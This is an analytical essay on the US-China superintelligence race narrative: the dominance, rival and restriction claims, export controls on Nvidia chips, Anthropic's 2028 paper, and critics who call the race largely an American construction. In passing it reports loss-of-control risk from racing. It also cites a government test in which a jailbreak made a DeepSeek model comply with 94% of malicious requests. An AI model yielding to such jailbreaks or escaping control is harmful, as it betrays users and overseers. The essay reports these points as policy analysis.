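# The superintelligence race as a national-security argument: what AI companies say, and how states have responded

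## What the talk of a superintelligence race claims

The idea of a superintelligence race is that states, above all the United States and China, are competing to build AI far more capable than people. In this view, the first to succeed will gain lasting power over the rest, and a country that slows down will lose. The idea's advocates are mostly American and include AI company executives, investors, officials and some researchers. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the technology industry has used the idea to argue for limits on chip sales to China, closer work with the military and less regulation at home.

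Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models, bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. It ran on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, and read "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war", according to Semafor's *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (2025). A QR code below the words linked to a letter.

In the letter, which Scale AI put on its website, Wang wrote that the United States was in "a new kind of technological arms race". He claimed that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were. He asked Trump to shift federal AI money away from algorithms, which by his figures took roughly 90% of it, and to copy the leading companies, which spend about 60% on computing power and 30% on data. He also asked for a task force to review regulations that affect the AI workforce,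 federal agencies ready for AI by 2027, and an aggressive energy plan. Finally, he wanted rules tailored to particular sectors and uses, and testing of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. He told Semafor, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal." Scale's business is data, so the spending advice suited the company, though Semafor's reporter thought it a huge mistake to dismiss such ideas as self-interested hype.

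Wang doesn't mention superintelligence in the letter. The war he describes is about government spending, adoption and electricity. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a strategy paper, also from 2025, in which Wang, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt warned about a race for superintelligence. They wrote that officials in such a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology rather than fall behind, and that if several powers did so, the result would be "global Russian roulette". Wang did not necessarily contradict himself. Although both contests are usually called a "race", a person can want to win one over spending and adoption and still dread one for superintelligence.

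### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), sets the bar at the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a system that does almost any task better, faster and more cheaply than a person. Whether someone has won the race can therefore depend on the definition. Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few say it has already arrived.

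Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might stand as far above people as people stand above frogs or fieldmice. Many who expect it think it will come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research. According to TIME, the hope inside the companies is to build an AI as good as a human software engineer, run a million copies, and wake up the next morning to a decade's worth of progress. Researchers call the runaway version of this process an intelligence explosion. It matters to the race argument because it could turn a small lead of a few months between two states into a gap that the slower one never closes.

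A decisive strategic advantage is a lead that lets its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the term its usual definition in 2014, meant a lead that allows "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the reasoning for how AGI could provide one in three steps: AGI automates most or all labour, large groups of AGI systems speed up science and the economy, and economic and technological superiority then turns into military superiority.

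A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad. The United States has applied them to China on a large scale since October 2022.

American officials have recently made this vocabulary less clear. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to the wording quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, SI covers whatever existing law treats as artificial intelligence, namely machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That would seem to include film recommenders.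 MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition.

So the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping set up that same month according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is about AI in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also used the new name for ordinary AI when he spoke in November of "any military decisions that SI makes", as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump had taken over an existing term of art, as Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out, and the race argument depends on its older, narrower sense.

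### The claims inside the narrative

The race narrative joins three claims:

- Whoever reaches superintelligence first gains lasting dominance (the dominance claim).
- The rival is trying to get there first (the rival claim).
- Therefore restrictions at home help the rival (the restriction claim).

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum break the argument into more parts. A believer in racing, they argue, typically assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it while competitors do not will hold a decisive strategic advantage, that the nation's security and prosperity depend on who that is, and that some other actor is racing or likely to race. The first three assumptions make up the dominance claim. From all four, the believer concludes that the state should not slow its own frontier development, whether by rules or by self-restraint, and so opposes regulation. The believer also concludes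 that the state should try to slow its competitors' development, which leads to support for export controls.

The claims usually appear together, but each can be true or false independently of the others. For example, superintelligence could bring dominance even if China is not trying to build it. Rendall and colleagues hold something close to this view. They take the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously and find that China "does not yet appear bent on racing". If that view is right, the United States has time, and its most urgent worry is whether its own conduct will lead China to start racing.

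Conversely, a rival might be racing to build superintelligence even though coming first would not bring lasting dominance. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a state with superintelligence. If they are right, the losers would still lose money and influence, but the winner could not dominate everyone else, and the others might eventually catch up.

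The restriction claim does not follow from the other two, even if both are true. A domestic rule helps the rival only if it slows frontier work enough to matter against the existing lead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that in September 2026 Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". If he is right, a safety test that delayed work by two months would leave a lead of at least ten months. Repeated delays could add up, and his figure may be wrong, but the effect has to be calculated for each rule. A rule may also give the leader something it needs, such as systems that it can control. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, told TIME that he saw no contradiction between AI safety and vigorous efforts to win. Wang himself accepted testing of frontier models in the letter behind his advertisement.

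The restriction claim can also be true when the other two are false. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that restrictions on American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. His argument did not depend on superintelligence. Several officials in Trump's second administration reject the idea that AGI is imminent but still argue that restrictions would help China. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned that China would win if the United States hobbled itself with unnecessary regulations. Trump has extended the warning to international rules, saying in Shenzhen in November 2026 that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as Hürriyet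 Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reported.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Proof that Beijing subsidises AI heavily would not show that it wants superintelligence, and proof that it wants superintelligence would not show that a particular law in California helps it.

### Three kinds of race

AI companies are racing each other. TIME reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all trying to build AI that can improve itself. Five American firms are together investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the actual race to AGI is mainly among companies based in the United States. An American firm that fears a domestic rival has a commercial reason to hurry, whatever China does.

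States also compete for markets and for military uses of AI. Sacks defined victory as meaning that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Wang's letter is another example of this competition. A month after it ran as an advertisement, Scale announced a deal with the government of Qatar, which Axios' *Global AI fight* (2025) counted as a win for an American company. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. States can lead or lag in such competition, but it has no finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore decline to call it a race, just as "there is no GDP race".

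A race between states to superintelligence would end when one of them gained a decisive strategic advantage. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes such a race. That same year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

Whether selling chips to China helps the United States win depends on which race a speaker means. If the aim is for the world to run on American technology, selling Nvidia's chips to Chinese firms can count as winning. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have an incentive to make its own. If the aim is to reach superintelligence first, the same sale helps a competitor. American policy has wavered between these views. The Trump administration allowed Nvidia to ship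 its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues read as a sign that Washington was not consistently racing. By the end of 2026, members of both parties in Congress were pressing for tighter controls (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump's slogan of September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", could refer to any of the three races.

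### From 2017 to 2026

American fears of losing an AI race to China began in 2017, according to Transformer. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the main steps the administration took in 2025.

- 2017: China's State Council publishes a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.
- 2018: Zuckerberg warns the US Senate about Chinese competitors.
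- 2021: A national commission under Eric Schmidt finds the United States insufficiently prepared for competition in AI.
- October 2022: The Biden administration imposes broad controls on chip exports to China.
- 2024: Aschenbrenner publishes his essay, and the commission advising Congress proposes a programme to acquire AGI.
- January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI; the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model; Wang's advertisement appears.
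- July 2025: Trump releases an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title.
- December 2025: Trump signs an executive order "to protect American AI innovation".
- September 2026: Trump and Xi agree on a channel for AI incidents; Trump renames AI "super intelligence".
- November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress; Trump and Xi agree to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

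Wang published his requests in January 2025 and told Semafor that the incoming administration was "listening". In July, Trump released a plan to remove regulatory barriers, speed up the building of AI infrastructure and buy more AI for the government. The plan overlaps a good deal with Wang's requests, but it might have looked much the same if Scale AI had asked for nothing. DeepSeek's new model had alarmed Washington in the same week as the advertisement, and many of the people Trump appointed had disliked Biden's AI policy long before then.

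Three factual questions therefore need separate answers. The first is what companies, their allies and officials said, and which race they meant. Speeches, essays, advertisements and lobbying papers can settle most of that. The second is what states did through laws, budgets, export rules and agreements, as opposed to what their leaders announced. The third is whether the talk caused those actions, or whether governments in Washington, Beijing and elsewhere would have done the same without it.

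## The view that the race is real and must be won

Americans who say their country must win the AI race agree that losing to China would be a disaster, but they disagree about whether winning means building superintelligence first or capturing the world market for AI. They therefore also disagree about whether to sell chips to China.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on how to control AI smarter than people until the company fired him in April 2024. That June he published the essay series *Situational Awareness*, in which the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues for winning a race to superintelligence.

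Aschenbrenner argues that a state with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best humans, and could go through decades of weapons development in a few years. He illustrates the value of such a lead with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. But the coalition had better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft, which Aschenbrenner treats as a lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might suffice if AI improved itself quickly enough.

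Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner adds that superintelligence would overcome even a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. This is the most speculative part of his argument, since it depends on weapons that nobody has built and on the other side failing to counter them.

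Aschenbrenner then argued that China could catch up, though he did not claim in 2024 that it was already racing. He wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI" and advised the United States to plan as if it would. China could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and Huawei's version gave only two to three times less performance for the money. In the previous decade, China had also built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He expected American companies to keep an advantage in algorithms equivalent to having ten or even a hundred times more computing power. But he thought their security was so poor that China could steal the algorithms, since someone could explain the essentials in a one-hour call.

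Aschenbrenner thinks losing to a dictatorship would be worse than losing an ordinary contest because the result might be permanent. A dictator whose army and police were obedient robots would not have to fear coups and rebellions, as dictators always have. He says he prefers democracy mainly because he isn't sure what the right values are, and democracies can correct their mistakes.

The argument also holds that hurrying now would make caution possible later. In the middle of an intelligence explosion, developers might need to pause for, say, six months to make sure they could control their systems. If the United States were two years ahead, it could do this and still lead by 18 months. If it were two months ahead, the same pause would put it four months behind, so it would probably not pause.

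Aschenbrenner doesn't think a treaty could do the same job. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a state could win by cheating for a few months. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous systems in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the benefits.

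Aschenbrenner's argument has two weak points. The first is that a lead makes anyone safer only if the leader uses it to pause, and a government or company that has raced for years would have to do so just as its power was growing fastest. He shows that a leader could pause without being overtaken, but not that it would. The second is that he expects China to accept his deal because it would know it had lost. He also writes that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous", since a state that was behind would have only a short time to disable the leader's data centres. If Chinese leaders believed his account of what superintelligence can do, they might attack before the deal was offered.

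### The entente and Anthropic's 2026 paper

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, comes to a similar conclusion in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects AI to improve human health almost automatically, but sees no strong reason to expect the same for democracy and peace. AI could make propaganda and surveillance much more effective, and autocrats rely on both. He therefore argues that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives.

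Amodei's "current guess" is that democracies should pursue what he calls an entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the rest would become isolated, until even the coalition's worst adversaries would be better off giving up the contest and accepting the same bargain. Amodei calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

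The entente would require more of China than Aschenbrenner's deal. Aschenbrenner would leave the Communist Party in charge at home, while Amodei hopes that AI will carry information censors can't block and help dissidents undermine repressive governments. A Chinese leader might accept second place in exchange for security, but would have much less reason to accept a settlement meant to weaken his rule.

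The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was against American national-security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Amodei later added a limit, writing in a January 2026 essay that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

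In *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic asked for specific policies. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028, the year by which the company expects AI to be transformative. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls and leads by 12 to 24 months, so China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States has done nothing or has loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and its army.

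The paper's main evidence is about computing power. It cites an analysis of the two companies' production plans which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Why, then, are Chinese models so close behind? Anthropic's answer is that Chinese companies get hold of American technology in three ways:

- They smuggle chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.
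- They rent computers abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia, which was possible because the law covered sales of chips and not their remote use.
- They copy American models by distillation, using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers on which they train their own.

Anthropic wants the government to close these routes and to promote exports of American AI. Its figures conflict with Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast that China would probably make enough good chips of its own within a few years, in which case export controls would delay China only briefly. If Huawei's output is as small as Anthropic says, the controls could delay China a good deal longer.

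Others read the same record differently. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12–14 months, and points out that it narrowed while Washington was tightening export controls. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of ignoring evidence against its beliefs. But one would expect the gap to narrow if the controls don't work, and also if they work but have large holes. To find out which is true, Washington would have to close the holes and see whether Chinese models fall further behind.

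Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic says that a long lead is good for safety. With Chinese labs close behind, it argues, American companies would feel pressure to release models without proper tests, and governments might be afraid to regulate. The paper reports that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any results from safety tests. An American government centre also tried a common trick for getting round safeguards on a DeepSeek model, which then complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. These figures are a good reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but they aren't evidence that American companies would use a longer lead to be more careful.

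### The market version

For David Sacks, winning the race means a world that runs on American technology. Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* quotes his White House colleague Sriram Krishnan making the same point: "Winning the AI race = market share."

Proponents reason that customers who build on one country's chips and models tend to stay with them. Once a hospital system or an army depends on a supplier, switching to another is slow and expensive. The supplier uses the revenue to fund its next products, and its government gains influence over the customer. In May 2025 Sacks justified sending advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia by citing the need to win the race, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) argues that the United States has to win on quantity and price as well as performance.

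Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, argues against Anthropic's paper in The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*. He says that most businesses don't need the best model, and that a Chinese model that did 80% of what the best American one could do for 20% of the price would win far more customers. He warns that "good enough" Chinese AI could become the world's default while the Americans defend their lead at the frontier.

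Nvidia applied this reasoning to China itself. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, called the export controls "a failure" that had only given China more reason to develop its own industry. On this view, if Chinese developers kept using Nvidia's chips, Huawei would have fewer customers and less money to improve its own chips.

The importance of an Nvidia chip in an Alibaba data centre depends heavily on when AGI arrives. Krishnan dismisses the idea that AGI is imminent, and if he is right, the chip is an ordinary product that will be out of date in a few years. But it could be part of the computer on which China automates AI research if Aschenbrenner is right that AGI is close.

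Amodei told a conference in Washington in September 2025 that selling such chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* reported. Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, partly disagreed at the same conference. She accepted that the government should control exports of the most advanced chips, but wanted American technology to spread around the world. Much of the practical dispute is therefore about which chips are too advanced to sell.

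### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the Biden administration's export limits. It was much less capable than the company's best chips but very useful for running trained models. The Trump administration blocked its sale in 2025, then allowed it after Huang lobbied the president in person, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). The administration planned to take 15% of the revenue. Security experts and officials from Trump's first term protested in a letter that allowing the sales endangered America's economic and military edge.

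Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". "Addicted" was an unfortunate word, because Britain once forced China to accept opium imports. Chinese officials told developers not to buy the H20, and in September 2025 they reportedly barred companies from buying another Nvidia chip. Huawei announced ambitious new chips that same week. Sacks took this to mean that China was "not desperate for our chips".

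Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, thought Sacks had fallen for propaganda. Huawei was promising a cluster of more than 520,000 new chips for 2026, but China could not make enough of the fast memory they needed. According to one forecast, China's main memory supplier would produce enough in 2026 for at most 300,000 of Huawei's existing chips. Hashim suspected that Beijing was pretending to be indifferent so that Washington would offer something better.

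In December 2025, after meeting Xi, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the rule that followed in January. Officials would judge each application separately instead of presuming denial. Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it sold to American customers for domestic use. Independent testers in the United States had to check the chips bound for China, and the government collected a 25% tariff as they passed through the country. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, made the market argument, saying that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

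How strictly the Commerce Department checked Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips is in dispute. Three people told The Information that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, was an empty building near Beijing. The New York Times found that its owners had ties to an investment firm under American restrictions, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*.

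But Beijing let very few of the chips in. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August China began to admit some H200s case by case. James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the American licences were thought to allow up to 100,000 chips per company, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

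On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration moved to limit chip sales to data centres abroad that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, one of the routes Anthropic had asked it to close. The next day Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the previous quarter. It gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Huang had left his post the week before, and Trump had never agreed to his request to sell the newer Blackwell chips. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures to the new American rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

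So the Chinese government did much of what American opponents of the sales had wanted their own government to do. Too few chips arrived to make China dependent or to speed up its research very much, so it is hard to say who was right about them. The government's actions count against Hashim's suspicion that Beijing was only holding out for a better offer, unless it really wanted Blackwell chips.

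### What each version needs to be true

The superintelligence version of the argument depends on superintelligence coming soon. A ban on selling a particular chip in 2026 matters most if the decisive period begins while that chip is still useful. Trent Kannegieter (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI around 2027 relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

For this view to hold, the country that reaches superintelligence first must also gain dominance before its rival catches up. That is doubtful, according to an essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, because Chinese labs would probably follow closely behind American ones, just as the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner can reply that a few years mattered less in the 1940s than a few months would in an intelligence explosion. That is a fair answer, but it makes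 his case depend on how fast the explosion is.

Finally, the leader must use some of its lead for safety. Amodei seems sincere about this, since in September 2026 he called on the industry to slow frontier development. But he doesn't control what other American companies or the White House would do with a lead he had helped protect.

The market version depends on the opposite assumption, that superintelligence is not imminent, because selling more chips than Huawei would matter little if a rival were about to build it. It also depends on customers staying loyal, and they often switch models. The Asia Society cites data from the coding tool Cursor in which the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025. The Asia Society also found that four of the six most used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many different models, were Chinese. By Krishnan's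 measure, the United States is not clearly winning, although OpenRouter is only one part of the market and Anthropic says that businesses still prefer closed models. Customers may well stay with a chip supplier longer than they stay with a model.

The market version supports selling chips to China only if two further conditions hold. Beijing must let its companies become dependent on American chips, which so far it has refused to do on any scale, and the sales must slow China's own chip industry. Anthropic points out that Beijing began its big semiconductor programmes years before the export controls of 2022, and it cites an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imports would delay self-sufficiency. If China is going to support Huawei regardless, selling Nvidia's chips to China just gives the country more computing power. These objections don't apply to sales to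 the Gulf states or Europe, where the market version is stronger.

### The money at stake

Nearly everyone in this dispute would profit from winning it. Aschenbrenner started an AGI investment fund when he published his essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, and a course page at Aalborg University puts the fund at more than $1.5 billion. Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models, and the policies it wants would hold back the companies that make them. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips. Leamer accuses Anthropic of using real dangers to justify regulations that would protect its position, and Transformer argues more broadly that the story of a race serves the people in Silicon Valley who tell it.

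These interests are a good reason to check what such people say, but they can't show that it is false. Nvidia stood to gain if the government believed that selling H200s to China helped the United States, and Anthropic stood to gain if the government believed the opposite. At least one of the two companies is wrong, but we can't work out which from the fact that both had money at stake.

Hashim's article on Huawei shows how to use such a suspicion. He noticed that China had a motive to exaggerate, then compared Huawei's promises with how much memory China could make. That comparison makes his argument persuasive. Anthropic is less careful when it says that the voices in China calling export controls futile are mainly officials and state media, "likely angling to influence US policymakers". That may be their motive, but they could still be right that the controls are futile.

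Leamer charges that Anthropic's basic plan is to set up strict safety rules at home and then negotiate with China. The company has lobbied for such rules outside the paper, but none of the three measures it asks for in the paper is a domestic safety rule. Leamer accepts two of the three at least in part, since he would close the loopholes in export controls and defend American models against distillation, but he doesn't think such measures are enough.

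Some of Anthropic's claims are easier to check than others. The charges in the Supermicro case are public, and outside analysts can estimate how many chips Huawei makes. Claims about distillation are harder to check because much of the evidence is in the account records of the companies that complain about it. OpenAI and Google have made the same complaint, but they also compete with Chinese labs. More useful evidence comes from a former ByteDance researcher, cited by Anthropic, who says Chinese labs use distillation as a shortcut instead of building their own supply of training data.

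## The view that the race is largely an American construction

Nearly everyone who says the race must be won lives in the United States or works for an American company. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge who studies the risks and governance of frontier AI, cites this in arguing that Americans have largely constructed the race to superintelligence. He also argues that the race could become real if enough people believe in it.

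### *The Most Dangerous Fiction*

Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that the United States and China compete over AI, but he rejects the claim that both are racing to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him as calling it plausible that AI will at some point give the leader a lasting global advantage.

Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He argues that many of these actors stand to gain from the story. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke say that American companies are racing each other and use the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it. His case depends on evidence such as the article's claims that China's leaders haven't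 made AGI a national target and that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt it is near.

He calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain permanent dominance, they would have a strong reason to start racing. The story of a race could therefore have been false in 2025 and become true a few years later, partly because people kept repeating it. He has worried about this for years, and *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites a 2018 paper he co-wrote for the point that the race narrative carries risks of its own, as well as those of an actual race.

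### Tracing the story from 2017 to 2026

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how the technology industry has used the race story. Liu's article in Transformer, much of which is based on the paper, draws on newspaper advertisements, white papers, testimony to Congress, essays, lobbying submissions and interviews with China specialists. The article begins with the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan and ends with the political groups that AI companies and investors funded before the 2026 midterm elections.

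According to the paper, people have used the same story to argue for different policies. Technology companies used it early on to head off regulation, and defence companies used it to argue for more military AI. Palantir and Scale AI both cited China when they pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. In the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale signed a $249 million deal in 2022. Under Biden, officials who feared that China would reach AGI first used the story to justify withholding chips. Under Trump, a different circle of companies and investors has used it to justify selling American technology widely and removing rules at home. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Liu it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

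The article also traces people's careers. Several officials behind Biden's chip controls had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, or in the White House science office. Michael Kratsios, who runs that office under Trump, used to be a managing director at Scale AI.

A record like this can show who said what, when, and what they were asking for, but not why they said it. Palantir's executives may have warned about China to sell software, or fear of China may have led them to sell software to the military. Their public statements would look much the same in either case.

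The record also can't show what effect talk of a race had. The Pentagon might have bought the same software if nobody had mentioned China. Measuring the effect would require comparing requests that mentioned China with similar requests that didn't, but a study of how companies used the argument mostly covers requests that did.

The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. It has also funded CSET and the think tank RAND, two of the organisations that, according to the article, appear to have shaped Biden's policy. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025.

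The authors therefore have financial ties to one of the networks they criticise. Hashim is also Transformer's editor, so the article isn't independent confirmation of the paper. He has argued that China needed American chips more than it admitted, so it is evidently possible to think the race story is oversold and still take export controls seriously.

### How a talking point became an institution

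The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, had already told part of this history in *US-China AI Race* (2023), which argues that the race grew from a "sporadic talking point" into an "increasingly institutionalized position". The timeline in the institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* starts with a November 2017 speech by Eric Schmidt, who predicted that China would catch up by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. By most estimates the best Chinese models were still months behind in 2026, so the first two predictions seem to have been wrong.

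Schmidt then chaired the national commission on AI that Congress had set up, which closed on 1 October 2021. That month he and Ylli Bajraktari, who had led the commission with him, started the Special Competitive Studies Project, a privately funded organisation with the same aims. Unlike the commission, it could go on making the case for as long as it had donors. They modelled it on a 1956 Rockefeller project on Cold War strategy, and it describes technology platforms as "tools of statecraft".

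The institute thinks this matters because officials who regard a company as a national asset tend to see any rule that burdens it as a loss to the country. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that the fear of an AGI race turns companies that promise AGI into strategic assets and helps them shape the policies that are supposed to govern them.

Schmidt's commission warned that the concentration of AI in a few large companies threatened American competitiveness, partly because start-ups couldn't afford enough computing power. A government plan for a shared national research resource cited this warning. But the AI Now Institute objected that the government would probably license the infrastructure from the same few companies, in which case the plan would have brought them more business.

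The institute also found that Washington had not fully accepted the argument. Technology companies had long said that breaking them up would help China. Biden rejected that reasoning in his July 2021 executive order on competition, which stated that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition, not tolerance of domestic ones. Meanwhile, China was getting tougher on Alibaba and Tencent, which made it harder to claim that only American companies faced such pressure.

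In a 2025 update, the AI Now Institute described an "AI arms race 2.0". Governments had previously been urged only to hold back rules; now they were also using investment, subsidies and export controls to help the leading American companies. But the export controls closed off a huge market to American suppliers, and Nvidia and Oracle were deeply unhappy.

Their unhappiness is hard to explain if the industry simply invented a threat for profit. Perhaps the companies lost control of a story they had promoted, or perhaps officials had reasons of their own. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) puts more weight on the officials. It reviews the academic and policy literature and concludes that state actors and policy commentators largely drove the framing, because they saw AI's combination of civilian and military uses as key to national security. A literature review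 can't establish who persuaded whom, but if this conclusion is right, the story may be mostly American even though companies weren't its main source.

### Triolo's critique

In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo traces the chip controls partly to a different source, researchers who worried about AI safety. They developed the idea of compute governance, which is that advanced AI needs so much specialised hardware that one can control its development by controlling the hardware. An influential 2018 report on malicious uses of AI highlighted the role of computing power. Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, co-wrote the report.

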